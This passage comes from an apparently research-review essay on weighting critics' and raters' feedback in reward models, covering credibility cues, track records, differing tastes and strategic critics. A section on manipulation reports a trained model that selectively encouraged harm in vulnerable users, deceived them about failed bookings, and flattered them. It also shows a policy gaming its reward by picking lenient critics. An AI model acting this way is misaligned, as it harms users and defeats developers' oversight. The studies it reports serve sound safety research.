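where λ runs from 0 for a selfish speaker to 1 for an altruistic one. Suppose a bad product costs the listener 1 and earns the speaker 1. For a friend with λ = 0.9, recommending it is worth −0.8, so the friend stays silent. For a salesman with λ = 0.1 it is worth 0.8, so he recommends it. The friend's recommendation is therefore good evidence about the product, and the salesman's is poor evidence because he would have made it anyway.

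Across 16 combinations of speaker and payment, each recommendation's influence on GPT-4o correlated at 0.94 with its influence on people and at 0.91 with the rational standard. Models built to reason at length did worse. DeepSeek-R1's correlation with the standard was 0.79 when it received the recommendation directly, but −0.14 when it advised a user who had received one.

The agreement almost disappeared with real advertisements. Wu and colleagues took 300 sponsored segments from YouTube videos, removed the brand names and asked three models to rate the product, the channel's trustworthiness and the benefit of the deal to the channel. Correlations with the rational standard ranged from about −0.01 to 0.19. Asking the models to consider the channel's intentions and incentives raised the highest correlation to 0.31. Shorter segments generally gave better results.

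These figures measure whether a model's ratings of products fit its own ratings of trust and incentives, not whether the products were good. Paid channels may differ less in their motives than a friend earning nothing and a stranger earning $1,000, which would lower the correlation even for a careful judge. The correlation still fell enough to suggest that a model that accounts well for motives in a short, tidy story may fail to account for them in a long review. These models are old, and newer ones may do better.

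### Credentials, majorities and the look of rigour

Models often respond to labels that are weak evidence of whether a source is right. *Whose Facts Win?* (Schuster, Gautam and Markert, 2026) tested 13 open models on pairs of conflicting claims about invented people, buildings and products. The models could not already know which claim was right, so the named source was the only reason to prefer one. Overall, they preferred government bodies to newspapers, and newspapers to private individuals and social media users. They also preferred newspapers with larger circulations and accounts with more followers. Academic titles, which influence people, made only a slight difference.

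Repetition could overturn this order. When two social media users gave the same version in separate tables, the models preferred it to the government's, a shift of 34 percentage points. They also preferred the social media version when a single user's table appeared twice, with a shift of 30 points. When two users shared one table, so the text appeared only once, the shift was 6 points and the models still preferred the government's version. The models were responding mainly to repeated text, so a critic who made the same complaint twice could count for nearly as much as two critics.

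Schuster and colleagues reduced this bias by up to 79% by training a small model, Gemma 3 4B, to answer the same way whether or not a table was repeated, and adding an instruction to consider credibility. The training used only newspapers and private individuals as sources, but the correction also worked for government bodies and social media users. This shows that a model can apply a learned way of handling sources to unfamiliar kinds of source, although this one had not learned which sources were right.

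The effect of a credential can also depend on the message. In an earlier study of 10,195 people in 24 countries, participants rated statements from a scientist as more credible than statements from a spiritual leader. *Whom to Trust About the Unseen* (2026) repeated the trials of 301 participants with language models, and in most comparisons the models rated the spiritual leader as more credible. They found him credible when he used New Age language but less so when he used the vocabulary of physics. A similar sense of fit between speaker and subject might lead a model to trust a poet's opinion of a villanelle more than her opinion of a drug dose, based on its associations with poets in general and without any evidence about this one.

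Technical detail can be as persuasive to a model as a source's title. In *Trust, but Don't Verify*, Pradhan and Goley (2026) showed six models a workplace discussion in which four sources gave different estimates. One source sometimes reported impossible statistics, such as a margin of error spanning 0.06 percentage points from a sample of 2,400, when the margin for a figure near 75% should span about 3.5 points. The models nearly always found the fault when asked to review that claim by itself. In the discussion, however, the impossible statistics increased the source's influence about 74% as much as valid ones did.

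Jargon had little effect on the models when it came from the wrong field. Some models noted the fault while reasoning but followed the source anyway. A checklist naming the exact errors made several models more sceptical of valid statistics too, and Pradhan and Goley conclude that it produced general suspicion. Their figures are a little more favourable to the checklist. For Claude Opus 4.5, it reduced the influence of impossible statistics by 0.39 and of valid ones by 0.18, on a scale where 1 means adopting the source's estimate outright.

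### Can models use a real track record?

A track record is better evidence than a title, but a model has to interpret it correctly. *How Much Do You Trust A Dog?* (2026) gave two models multiple-choice questions with four options, along with the choice of a predictor whose accuracy the prompt stated. If the predictor is right with probability p and otherwise picks evenly among the three wrong options, its choice should multiply the odds of the option it names by

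3p / (1 − p)

At 25% accuracy this equals 1, so the choice is uninformative. At 0% it equals zero, so the named option must be wrong. Yet both models shifted substantially towards the named option in both conditions. A poet who had watched Ben's advice fail would instead treat his approval as a bad sign.

Current models do better at deciding how far to rely on a partner. *Can LLMs Trust Appropriately?* (Chu and Huang, 2026) tested seven models on 324 scenarios in which a model could delegate work to a partner, check it, help with it or take over. Each scenario had three decisions, and the model saw the results of earlier ones. The rules and costs were explicit enough for the researchers to calculate the best choice every time. OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol made all three decisions correctly in 96.9% of scenarios, while the other six models did so in 56.5% to 81.5%.

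Most of the weaker models reacted too strongly to the evidence. In one case, the best policy was to keep a basic contract after a partner succeeded and, after a failure, switch to one that rewarded performance. Gemini 3.8 Flash and Claude Sonnet 5 chose the performance contract after a success and a still more protective one after a failure. In another set of scenarios, the models together bought 108 unnecessary checks, 61 of which could not have reduced later costs even if they had been free.

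GPT-5.6 Sol's score is strong evidence that a language model can use a partner's track record to decide sensibly how much to rely on that partner. But the prompt told every model how the partner's reliability worked. A novelist isn't given such rules about her editor, so she has to find out whether one good suggestion predicts another.

*BaRe-Mem* (2026) describes a system that learns how reliable its advisers are from verified answers, instead of being told in the prompt. A language model consults several advisers, and a separate memory estimates the chance that each answer is right. The estimate combines a term for the adviser's record on similar questions with a term for the content of the answer. Before any answers have been verified, the estimate for every adviser is one half. All advisers share the content term, so in principle it can help the system assess a new adviser's first answer.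 Only the memory learns, while the language model itself stays frozen.

### Giving a reward model information about the critic

A reward model could take information about critics as input, alongside the prompt and the responses. The simplest addition is an identity code for each critic, which lets the model learn, for example, that critic 17 likes rhyme. The code doesn't help with a new critic, because the model hasn't trained on her votes. A list of each critic's past judgements, with the results where they are known, is more useful because the model can use it even for new critics.

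What the model has to predict is equally important. If it learns to predict each critic's vote, it learns what they like. To learn who is reliable, it has to predict something that happens after the vote, such as which of two stories more readers finished. Its prediction would take the form

P(A does better | both works, the votes, the critics' records, their reasons)

*Modeling Annotator Disagreement with Demographic-Aware Experts and Synthetic Perspectives* (2025) tests a system that predicts individual ratings partly from demographic information. The system was more accurate than jury learning on a dataset of safety ratings where people often disagreed, and the tests included people absent from the training data. But it scores well by predicting the rating a person will give, even if that rating is wrong.

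Written reasons give the model something to check. Suppose an unknown critic rejects a villanelle because its first refrain is missing from line 12. If the model looks and the refrain is missing, the vote deserves weight no matter who cast it. If the refrain is there, the critic has made a mistake that should lower her standing. When a critic says only that the poem didn't move her, the model has nothing to verify, so her record matters more.

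*PrivacyAlign* (2026) comes close to using such material. Its reward comes from a language model that compares two new responses after reading several people's annotations of earlier responses to the same prompt. The model is instructed to treat the annotations as guidance and use its own judgement, because annotators may disagree or miss things. But this judge is not trained further, so it cannot learn from one prompt that an annotator is careless and apply that to the next.

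Pradhan and Goley's results suggest having the model check each reason separately before it sees how the critics voted, since their models could find faults in claims they reviewed alone. But those models also criticised every valid claim they reviewed that way, so a developer would first need to measure how often the model rejects sound reasons.

### A direct experiment

The most direct test would be to train a language model to predict later outcomes from critics' opinions, then test it on critics and an art form that were not in its training data. Researchers could train it on pairs of poems, short stories and songs whose eventual audience response they already know. In each round, the model would see two works, four critics' votes and reasons, and each critic's last ten votes with their results. It would predict which work did better and receive a reward if it was right.

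The researchers would hide each critic's overall accuracy and assign names and job titles at random, so that the model could rely only on the critics' records, their reasons and the works themselves. The majority of critics would have to be wrong in a good share of rounds, or the model could score well by siding with the majority.

Suppose a critic who was right on 8 of her last 10 votes prefers A, and three critics who were each right on 5 of 10 prefer B. If one imaginary right vote and one wrong vote are added to each record, her log-odds weight is 1.10 and theirs are zero. Based on the records alone, A has a 75% chance of being better. The researchers could then swap her record with one opponent's and change nothing else, and the chance should fall to 25%. A model that gave the same answer both times would not be using the records.

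Similar changes would isolate other influences. Rewriting a reason in a more confident tone should make no difference, but replacing a true observation with a false one should. Another version of the model would be given the works without the critics' feedback, because a system can learn to predict popularity directly, as Scientific Judge did from citations.

For the final test, the researchers would use new critics with no records and an unfamiliar form, such as circus acts. The model could at first judge the critics only by their reasons, and results would then arrive one at a time. Even after ten results, a critic who is right 80% of the time would have only about a 78% chance of having a better record than one who is right 60% of the time. The model's accuracy should still improve as the records grow, and exceed that of a formula that uses the records alone. If the model succeeded with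 new poetry critics but failed with circus acts, it would probably have learned how to recognize good poetry critics rather than how to assess critics in general.

Researchers have already carried out several parts of this separately.

| Part of the experiment | Closest existing work | What is missing |
|---|---|---|
| Learning reliability from results during training | Krasheninnikov and colleagues | Random tags stand in for critics, and the test reuses them |
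| Relying on a partner according to past results | Chu and Huang | The prompt explains how reliability works |
| Estimating reliability from verified answers | *BaRe-Mem* | A separate memory does the learning |
| Handling critics absent from training | *Modeling Annotator Disagreement with Demographic-Aware Experts and Synthetic Perspectives* | The system predicts ratings, not who is right |
| Reading critics' annotations before scoring | *PrivacyAlign* | The judge learns nothing from one prompt to the next |
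| Learning from later outcomes | Scientific Judge | The input contains no critics' opinions |
| Applying the skill to an unfamiliar art form | No published test appears to exist | The whole test |

The last stage could use the acts and the public's response to them from Berg's circus study at modest cost. The researchers would have to collect written reasons from new critics and give the model either the videos or detailed descriptions of them.

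## What if critics differ in taste rather than skill?

A model could learn which poetry critics to trust by treating an audience's later response as the right answer and checking the critics' votes against it. But no single response can be the right answer for readers who want different kinds of poem. A critic who loves strict form may be a good guide for one reader and a bad one for another, so her reliability depends on the reader.

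Most methods that learn from votes which critics to trust assume that all the critics share one standard. If 70 of 100 critics liked rhyme and the other 30 disliked it just as consistently, TriTrust-PBRL would learn to reward rhyme and treat the 30 as adversaries, because it can't distinguish a difference in taste from deliberate errors.

### Hume's true judges

The philosopher David Hume tried to find a shared standard in his essay *Of the Standard of Taste* (1757). He accepted that beauty is a feeling in the reader and not a property of the poem, which seems to make every reader's feeling equally correct. But he thought it absurd to rank John Ogilby, a minor poet, alongside Milton. So he looked for good judges instead of rules for good art.

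Hume defines the standard of taste as the joint verdict of true judges, who have good sense, the delicacy to perceive small details, practice in the art, experience of comparing works, and freedom from prejudice. He illustrates delicacy with a story adapted from *Don Quixote*, in which two men taste wine from a barrel. Both call it good, but one notices a hint of leather and the other a hint of iron. People laugh at them until someone empties the barrel and finds an old key on a leather strap.

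The key found in the wine barrel is an outside check that proves a minority noticed something real, but it does not prove that a hint of iron makes wine worse. Similarly, we can show a reader that a villanelle is missing a refrain, but not that she should mind.

Critics of Hume object that his account is circular. If good art is what true judges approve of, and we recognise true judges by their approval of good art, we can't identify either without knowing the other. Peter Kivy replied in *Hume's Standard of Taste: Breaking the Circle* (1967) that we can recognise some of the marks of a true judge without deciding which art is good. Good sense, delicacy and freedom from prejudice show up outside the arts too, as in Hume's story of the wine tasters. Practice and comparison are harder cases, because someone has to decide which works are worth practising on.

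Even if we can find the judges, a reader may ask why she should care what they like. In *Hume's Standard of Taste: The Real Problem* (2002), Jerrold Levinson calls this the real problem. He argues that when a work has pleased people across many periods and cultures, its lasting appeal suggests that it can give unusually rewarding experiences. For him, true judges are the people best able to appreciate such works. If they approve of another work, the reader is likely to find it more rewarding than what she enjoys now.

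Levinson's reply suggests testing critics on works that have lasted. A developer could use little-known poems that specialists have valued for centuries, so that critics could not pass by recognising famous ones. But survival is an imperfect sign of quality, because schools and publishers help decide what survives.

Hume accepted that no judge could settle differences in taste that come from temperament or culture. A reader might prefer Ovid at twenty, Horace at forty and Tacitus at fifty without ever being wrong. He thought we choose a favourite author as we choose a friend, for a similar disposition. If so, a reader may do better to look for critics who resemble her than for the best critics.

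### Finding critics with similar taste

Suppose a reader and three critics have each rated the same five poems from 1 to 5. The critics have also read two other poems, A and B, that the reader hasn't.

| | Five shared poems | Correlation with the reader | Poem A | Poem B |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Reader | 1, 2, 3, 4, 5 | | ? | ? |
| Dora | 1, 3, 2, 4, 5 | 0.9 | 5 | 3 |
| Emil | 2, 4, 1, 5, 3 | 0.3 | 3 | 4 |
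| Farah | 5, 4, 1, 2, 3 | −0.6 | 1 | 5 |

The correlation is 1 when two people's ratings rise and fall together exactly, 0 when they are unrelated and −1 when they are opposite. To calculate it here, we subtract the average rating, 3, from each rating, multiply the reader's result by the critic's for each poem, add up the products and divide by 10. For Dora the products are 4, 0, 0, 1 and 4, which add up to 9, so the correlation is 9/10.

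The reader could follow the average, which is 3 for A and 4 for B, and choose B. She could copy Dora and choose A. Or she could weight each critic by the correlation, again measuring ratings from 3:

A: 0.9 × 2 + 0.3 × 0 − 0.6 × (−2) = 3.0

B: 0.9 × 0 + 0.3 × 1 − 0.6 × 2 = −0.9

This also favours A, partly because Farah dislikes it. For a second reader who rated the five poems 5, 4, 3, 2 and 1, all the correlations change sign, and the same calculation favours B. Farah is now the most useful critic to agree with. The critics haven't changed, so no single set of trust weights could serve both readers.

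However, five poems are too few to be confident in these correlations. If a critic put the five in random order, her correlation with the reader would reach 0.9 about 4% of the time. Among 249 strangers with unrelated taste, we would expect about ten to appear as similar to the reader as Dora does.

Analytis, Barkoczi and Herzog (2017), in *Social learning strategies for matters of taste*, measured how much experience a person needs before similarity becomes useful. They randomly divided 14,000 people, who had each rated the same 100 jokes from −10 to 10, into communities of 250. They then simulated each person having heard only between 5 and 75 of the jokes. For every pair from another 25 jokes, they used the other members' ratings to predict which one the person would find funnier, and checked the prediction against the person's own ratings.

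The strategies ranged from ignoring similarity to relying on it completely:

- averaging everyone's ratings
- averaging the ratings of everyone whose taste seemed at least minimally similar
- weighting everyone by similarity
- averaging the ten most similar people
- copying the single most similar person.

When people had experience with only five jokes, strategies that mainly averaged others' opinions worked best for more than 80% of them. Weighting opinions by similarity and following the ten most similar people both began to beat the plain average after about 15 jokes. By 75 jokes, mainly averaging was best for only about 10% of people. Copying one person was almost never the best strategy, because it ignored the opinions of others who were nearly as similar and depended on having found the right person.

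Similarity becomes useful only after many ratings because real differences in taste are small compared with the errors in measuring them. If two people's tastes are unrelated, their measured correlation over n jokes still varies by chance, with a standard deviation of about 1/√(n − 1). That is 0.5 after five jokes and 0.27 after 15. A typical person's correlations with everyone else, calculated over all 100 jokes, had a standard deviation of only 0.13.

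How much experience someone needs also depends on their taste. For people with mainstream taste, the average of everyone's ratings predicted more than 70% of choices, and those who were about equally similar to everybody never gained from relying on the people most like them. For people whose taste ran against the majority's, the average did worse than guessing. They could benefit from following the ten most similar people even after hearing few jokes. A poet with unusual taste therefore has the most to gain from finding the right readers. But Analytis and colleagues note that people tend to befriend others like themselves, and in such a group a simple average may be enough.

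The study shows how well the strategies would work, but not whether people use them. It also scores advice by whether it predicts what someone already enjoys. A poet may want a critic who changes what she enjoys, and this method would count that critic's early advice as a mistake.

RLHF raters rarely vote on enough of the same pairs for a developer to use similarity in this way. The developer would have to give all raters some of the same pairs, or use a model to predict how each rater would have voted on the others' pairs.

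### How people discount advice

People seem to use advice from those with different preferences, but cautiously. In *Flexible integration of social information despite interindividual differences in reward*, Witt, Toyokawa and colleagues had participants play a game in groups of four. Each player searched their own grid for the squares with the highest rewards and could see where the others had searched and what they had found. Rewards on the four grids had a correlation of about 0.6, so good squares were usually in the same area for everyone, but the best square differed between players.

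In the first experiment, 128 players moved closer to places where someone else had found a high reward, though less than they did after finding one themselves. They often chose a square next to one where another player had succeeded instead of copying that player's choice. In the second experiment, 132 people scored higher when they could see the others' results than when they played alone.

The model that best matched their behaviour treats another player's result like one's own, but with extra noise. If a player knows nothing else about a square, her estimate of its value moves towards the other player's result by a fraction of roughly

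1 / (1 + s)

where s is the extra noise. In simulations the best value of s was about 3.3, which moves the estimate 23% of the way. The value that fitted people's choices in the first experiment was about 12.6, or 7%. They learned from others but discounted them more than they should have, and those who discounted less generally earned more.

An artist might use a critic's advice in the same way, by trying something close to what worked for the critic. But no critic in the game was more similar to the player than any other, so it can't show whether people learn to discount each one by the right amount. Witt and colleagues also suggest that discounting heavily may save mental effort, in which case it would not be just a mistake.

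### Can one system keep several standards?

A reward model that gives each poem one score cannot match the judgements of two critics who disagree. It can match both only if its prediction depends on whose judgement it is predicting.

Mitchell Gordon and colleagues introduced jury learning in 2022. Their system predicted how each person in a dataset would rate the toxicity of an online comment. An operator specified the make-up of a jury, such as how many members should be women or belong to a group that often receives abuse. The system filled the seats with matching raters and combined their predicted ratings into a verdict. The juries that practitioners chose changed 14% of the classifications.

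That result shows that the choice of jury matters, but not that the new verdicts were better. For poetry, a developer could fill half the seats with poets and half with general readers, then change the proportions without collecting new votes. A person chooses whom to trust and can inspect that choice, but the system does not learn who deserves a seat. The method also depends on how well the model predicts each juror's votes, and a poet who had cast few votes would be hard to predict.

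A system can try to learn what a person values in a text, rather than predict their votes from their identity. *The Reader is the Metric* (Marco, Gonzalo and Fresno, 2025) describes a reader's opinion of a story as a weighted sum of the story's features, such as sentence length or how varied its topics are. Suppose story A scores 0.9 for ease of reading and 0.2 for variety, and story B scores 0.4 and 0.8. A reader who gives ease a weight of 0.7 and variety 0.3 values A at 0.69 and B at 0.52. A reader with the reverse weights values A at 0.41 and B at 0.68. Both readers are consistent, and we can learn what each wants from how they disagree.

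The researchers used five existing datasets with 1,471 stories and 101 readers. They measured 17 features of each story and trained a separate model to predict each reader's preferences. They used a more flexible model than a weighted sum because it predicted better. They then grouped the readers by which features mattered most in these models, without using information about who was an expert.

Preferences fell into two profiles. For most general readers, sentence structure, vocabulary and readability mattered most. For most literary experts, the variety of themes, sentence rhythm and changes in emotional tone mattered more. Creative writing students were divided between the two profiles. This fits the earlier finding that experts and general readers preferred different literary passages.

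The profiles may partly reflect which texts people read, though. Sixty-eight of the 101 readers were business students judging film synopses of about 80 words, while one group of experts compared AI stories with fiction from *The New Yorker*. A feature that hardly varies among texts that short can't explain anyone's preferences, even if the reader cares about it. To separate the readers' influence from the texts', researchers would need experts and general readers to judge the same stories. Marco and colleagues acknowledge that their data show associations, not causes.

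Some systems contain several scoring components but still apply one standard to everybody. PrefMoE, which routes simulated robots' movements to different parts of a reward model, is an example. Yuan, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *PrefMoE*, gave it four such parts. For each movement m, a router assigns them weights g that add up to 1, and the reward is

r(m) = g₁(m)r₁(m) + g₂(m)r₂(m) + g₃(m)r₃(m) + g₄(m)r₄(m)

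An extra term in training discourages the router from sending everything to one part. The researchers trained the model on preferences from a crowd of 100 people and used its rewards to teach simulated robots to run and hop. The average score was 84.3, compared with 77.4 for the same design with only one part. On tasks such as opening a door, where ten people supplied the labels, the averages were 74.6% and 73.4%, too close to establish a difference, as we would expect if the extra parts help with varied opinions.

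Yuan and colleagues think the parts may learn different criteria, such as stability and speed. But the formula depends only on the movement, not on the critic, so the model still pools conflicting votes on the same pair. A version for poems could learn one standard for sonnets and another for free verse, but it could not give two readers different scores for the same sonnet unless the router also took the reader's identity as an input.

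### Learning one person's taste

A system that follows one person avoids the compromise but has very little data. In *Learning Individual Scientific Taste with Privileged Hindsight Distillation*, Fan, Wang and colleagues (2026) tried to learn what seven researchers in quantum algorithms wanted from a research proposal. Each researcher made 15 comparisons for the system to learn from and another 10 to test it.

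A language model first scores every proposal from 0 to 3 on six criteria, including novelty, generality and depth. These scores are the same for every researcher. The system starts with weights that represent a general preference and adjusts them for each researcher as comparisons arrive. It can also add rules for preferences that depend on context. It keeps a rule only if the rule improves predictions of comparisons left out during fitting and doesn't make any correct prediction wrong.

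Starting from a general preference is a form of shrinkage, and it accounted for most of the system's performance. The full system scored 0.693 on the test comparisons, the general preference alone scored 0.680, and the best competing method scored 0.642. The score is the share of comparisons that a method predicted correctly in both orders of presentation, weighted toward those where the researcher was confident. The full system's gain over the general preference alone amounts to roughly one more correct answer in 70 comparisons, so it is weak evidence that the system learned individual taste.

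Two of the researchers judged the same ten pairs and made opposite choices on five. A single general preference can't correctly predict both people's choices on any of those five pairs, but the personalised system did so on three. Across all ten pairs, personalisation raised the number of correct predictions from four to eight for one researcher and lowered it from seven to six for the other.

In another test, 20 researchers from several fields explored proposals ranked both by the personalised system and by a language model given the researcher's full history in a single prompt. Where the rankings disagreed and the researcher engaged more with one proposal than the other, they favoured the personalised system's choice 68% of the time. This suggests that an explicit model of someone's taste is more useful than a long prompt, but the test did not include a ranking based on the general preference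 alone.

### Whose taste should count?

Even if a system can predict many tastes, someone must still decide which ones it should serve. Suppose again that 70 of 100 readers prefer poem A and 30 prefer poem B, and that ten of the 100 are poets, nine of whom prefer B.

People who defend expertise would train the model to write like B, which would disappoint 70 readers today. They usually justify this by saying that many of the 70 would come to prefer B with more experience. At least 21 would have to change their minds before B had a majority. Levinson's argument gives some reason to expect a change, but the studies of AI prose did not follow readers over time. Defenders could instead say that B is better even if the 70 never enjoy it. No survey of readers could then count against the claim, and the developer would have to explain to the 70 why they should accept a model they like less.

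Those who want audiences to count equally with experts reply that people need no qualifications to decide what to enjoy. They can also point to the sociologist Pierre Bourdieu, who argued in *Distinction* (1979) that taste follows class and education, and that people use it to mark their status. If he is right, giving experts extra votes might favour one social group's preferences.

Equal votes would produce a model that writes like A and pleases 70 readers, but the other 30 would never get the poem they preferred. If the model instead wrote A for a random 70% of readers and B for the rest, both tastes would be represented, but only 58% of readers would get the poem they preferred (0.7 × 0.7 + 0.3 × 0.3). Equal votes also give no extra weight to a poet who has noticed a real fault, and the developer still chooses who votes.

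Letting each user decide could in principle please all 100. But if the system has to infer their tastes, it does better than giving everyone A only if it is right about more than 70 of them. The simulations with jokes suggest that it may do worse than giving everyone A when a user is new. A user could name the critics she wants to follow, though a beginner may not know whose advice would suit her. A user who picks her own critics would also lose some of what an artist gets from a demanding peer, who may dislike the very thing she hoped to have praised.

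Personal choice does not remove the developer's influence. Fan and colleagues fitted their general preference to the majority votes of three language models, which had seen later evidence such as citations, rather than to a survey of researchers. They then replaced it with three alternatives and adapted each to the same researchers using the same 15 comparisons. The final scores ranged from 0.583 to 0.693, so the starting point still mattered after the system had learned from each person. Someone who uses a system only a few times may therefore get a taste the developer chose, even if the settings let her choose her own.

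## What happens when the system or its critics can influence the weights?

If a policy picks its own critics, it can earn more reward by picking those who are easiest to please. This differs from a reader choosing critics who share her taste, which may be reasonable.

Suppose three critics score a poem 0.9, 0.6 and 0.4, and the policy that wrote it can also set their trust weights. The weights can't be negative and must add up to 1. The policy's reward is

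0.9w₁ + 0.6w₂ + 0.4w₃

Equal weights give a reward of 0.63. Moving weight from the second or third critic to the first raises the reward, so the policy does best with w₁ = 1, which gives 0.9. The same holds for any number of critics, because a weighted average can't exceed the highest score in it.

The poem is no better than before, and the policy now has less incentive to improve it. If the critics score a revision 0.85, 0.8 and 0.7, the reward rises from 0.63 to 0.78 with equal weights, but falls from 0.9 to 0.85 with all the weight on the first critic. In the second case, training would push the policy away from the better draft.

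The argument applies when the weights and the policy are trained to increase the same reward. TriTrust-PBRL instead fits its weights to the critics' votes, and Cooke's classical model sets them from test questions, so neither gives a critic more weight for being generous. A policy can still raise its reward by changing what the critics say.

### Users who are easier to influence

In *On Targeted Manipulation and Deception when Optimizing LLMs for User Feedback*, Williams, Carroll and colleagues (2024) trained Llama 3 8B, a small open model, on thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings from users simulated by other language models. In one experiment, most users approved of sound advice, but a few also approved when the model encouraged them to do something harmful. Even when these users made up only 2% of the total, the model learned to recognise them from details they gave about themselves and to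 behave badly only with them.

A small calculation shows why the size of the group matters so little. Suppose good advice earns a reward of 0.6 from every user, while harmful encouragement earns 1 from the 2% who are easily influenced and nothing from the rest. A model that can't tell users apart would average 0.6 by giving everyone good advice or 0.02 by giving everyone harmful encouragement, so it gives good advice. A model that can tell them apart averages 0.608 by giving harmful encouragement only to the 2%. The average barely rises, but the model earns 0.4 more in each conversation with an easily influenced user, however rare such users are.

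Developers could easily miss this. The GPT-4o update flattered users in general, but this model misbehaved with only one user in fifty, and it scored about the same as before training on standard tests for sycophancy and toxicity. Mixing safety examples into the training data did little to prevent the harm. Using another model to filter out bad conversations worked better in some settings, but in a travel-booking task the trained model stopped claiming that failed bookings had succeeded and began talking users out of booking instead.

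Later work supports parts of this finding. *Who's in Charge?* (2026) examined users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings of conversations with Claude, Anthropic's chatbot. Users gave above-average ratings to conversations that risked weakening their control over their own beliefs or choices. The incentive therefore exists in real feedback, though the comparison doesn't show that any model has learned to exploit it. *Reinforcement Learning from User Feedback* (2025) found a milder effect after training a model to earn "love" reactions. The share of its messages containing "bye" rose from 0.72% to 2.8% in the most heavily trained version, because users tend to give "love" reactions at the end of a conversation.

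Two other studies used simulated people. In *Moloch's Bargain* (2025), training models to win over an audience increased misaligned behaviour on most tests, whether the researchers described audience members with biographies or with traits such as age and income. *Lowering the Bar for Everyone* (2026) reports that training on simulated users' reactions shifted a model's judgements of personal disputes towards validating the user. This shift depended on the simulated users rewarding validation more strongly when they were seeking it, and several results varied between training runs. The evidence that models single out particular users still comes from simulations.

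Williams and colleagues point out that a model usually knows nothing about the rater who will judge its answer, so it can exploit only weaknesses that raters have in common. This gives paid raters some protection, which selective trust could remove. A developer can give the reward model each critic's identity and withhold it from the policy, but if the same pharmacist judges every medical answer, the policy can still learn to please him.

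### Critics who want influence

Once critics can earn influence, they have a reason to act strategically. Suppose a critic votes honestly and is right 98 times in a row. If the system adds one imaginary right vote and one imaginary wrong vote to her record, her log-odds weight is ln(99/1), or 4.60. She then starts voting for a friend's poems whatever their quality. After ten wrong votes her weight is ln(99/11), or 2.20, so her vote still counts as much as that of an honest peer who is right 90% of the time.

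A critic can also misreport her preferences to increase the weight her feedback gets. Hao and Duan (2026) prove in *Truthful Online Preference Aggregation for LLM Fine-Tuning in Mobile Crowdsourcing* that Dawid and Skene's method encourages this. The method scores critics largely by how well they match the majority, so a critic who expects everyone else to choose poem A gains by choosing A too, even if she thinks B is better. If critics respond to this incentive, the developer loses the dissent that might have revealed a mistake by the majority.

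Scoring critics against a later outcome doesn't guarantee honesty either. Hao and Duan give an example in which critics report the probability that the first of two answers will prove right. The outcome counts as 1 if the first answer is right and 0 if not. The system gives a report a weight of 1 if it is within 0.2 of the outcome, 0.5 if it is between 0.2 and 0.5 away, and 0 if it is further off. A critic who believes the probability is 0.6 can expect a weight of 0.3 if she reports it honestly, but she can double her expected weight to 0.6 by reporting 0.8 instead.

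Their remedy is to penalise the squared error:

new w = old w × (1 − α × average squared error)

Here α is a small step size. A critic who believes 0.6 expects a squared error of 0.24 if she reports 0.6, and 0.28 if she reports 0.8. Her expected error is always lowest when she reports what she believes, so honesty gives her the highest expected weight.

The exact form of the rule matters, though perhaps only slightly. Hao and Duan prove that under a common alternative called Hedge, which multiplies the old weight by e^(−α × error), honest reporting is not always a critic's best strategy. But with a step size of 0.05, a critic who believes 0.6 would gain most by reporting about 0.602. That distortion seems too small to explain why Hedge did so much worse in their experiments.

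In simulations with five critics, the most accurate one held over 90% of the total weight after 500 rounds. The researchers also fine-tuned GPT-2 to say whether a radio channel was busy, and their rule beat the alternatives. But they counted only the questions that the tuned model got right and the original got wrong, ignoring those where the tuned model did worse. The task also had a physical answer that the system could check afterwards, and there is no such answer for a poem.

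The proof assumes that critics want weight for its own sake, but the critic with the talented friend is willing to give up weight for something else.

### What honesty costs

*Strategyproof Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (Kleine Buening, Gan and colleagues, 2025) studies critics who care about what the finished policy does. Each critic's preferences are her own weighted sum of known features, and she judges a fixed set of comparisons. The system tries to maximise the critics' average satisfaction. A method is strategyproof if no critic can gain by misreporting, whatever the others report.

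One example from Kleine Buening and colleagues can be adapted to poems. Critic 1 cares only about metre and critic 2 only about humour. Poem A scores 0.5 on both, while poem B scores 0.75 for metre and 0 for humour. If both critics are honest, A wins with a total of 1 against 0.75. But if critic 1 claims to dislike humour as much as she likes metre, her stated value for A falls to 0, A's total falls to 0.5, and B wins. Her actual satisfaction rises from 0.5 to 0.75, while critic 2's falls from 0.5 to 0. Kleine Buening and colleagues prove that, in the worst case, a single strategic critic can make the policy learned by one published method almost worthless.

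If a method is strategyproof, meaning that no critic ever has a reason to lie, the average satisfaction of k critics can be as low as 1/k of the best possible. The proof builds on a classic result about elections, that a strategyproof voting rule must either follow one fixed voter or choose between two fixed options. If the rule follows one critic, she has no reason to lie because she gets what she asks for, and the others have none because their reports don't matter. But suppose she values poem X at 1 and poem Y at 0.99, while nine others value X at 0 and Y at 1. The rule picks X, for an average satisfaction of 0.1, when Y would have given 0.999. Choosing between two fixed options is no better if everyone dislikes both.

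This limit describes the worst case, and critics whose tastes overlap may lose much less. It doesn't contradict Hao and Duan's result, because it concerns differences in taste, where no later outcome can show who was right.

Kleine Buening and colleagues therefore settle for a method that makes lying nearly useless. They call it Pessimistic Median of MLEs, after the maximum likelihood estimates in its first step:

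1. Estimate how much each critic values each feature, using only her own votes.
2. Work out the range of values consistent with those votes.
3. Take the median across critics for each feature, allowing for all these ranges.
4. Choose the policy that does best under the least favourable medians.

Using the median limits how much critics can change the result by exaggerating. If five critics value rhyme at 0.2, 0.3, 0.5, 0.6 and 0.7, the mean is 0.46 and the median is 0.5. If the last critic claims 10 instead, the mean rises to 2.32 but the median stays at 0.5.

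With d features, k critics and n comparisons per critic, the most a critic can gain by lying is roughly proportional to √(d/n), multiplied by a factor that is larger when her comparisons cover the possible policies poorly. Quadrupling her comparisons halves this limit. The shortfall from the best possible policy has two parts, one proportional to √(d/k) and the other to k√(d/n), so adding critics reduces the first part but increases the second. If the number of critics goes from 10 to 20, each critic must make four times as many comparisons to keep the second part from growing.

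Real datasets fall far short of what this requires. The study that found two reader profiles measured 17 features, and NVIDIA's raters cast about 25 votes each. With d = 17 and n ≈ 25, √(d/n) is about 0.82 even without the other factors, so the guarantee would mean little.

The method also requires policies that can produce, on average, every combination of features within a given range, so that it can settle each feature separately. In poetry, strict metre and rhyme restrict the choice of words, so a critic might still gain on one feature by misreporting her view of another. The paper contains proofs but no experiments.

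Taking the median also doesn't keep critics honest if each wants the system to select their own report. Hao and Duan (2024) analysed this case in an earlier version of their work, *Online Learning from Strategic Human Feedback in LLM Fine-Tuning*, and found that the critics all end up giving the same answer, which may not be any critic's real opinion.

### How many critics is the system really using?

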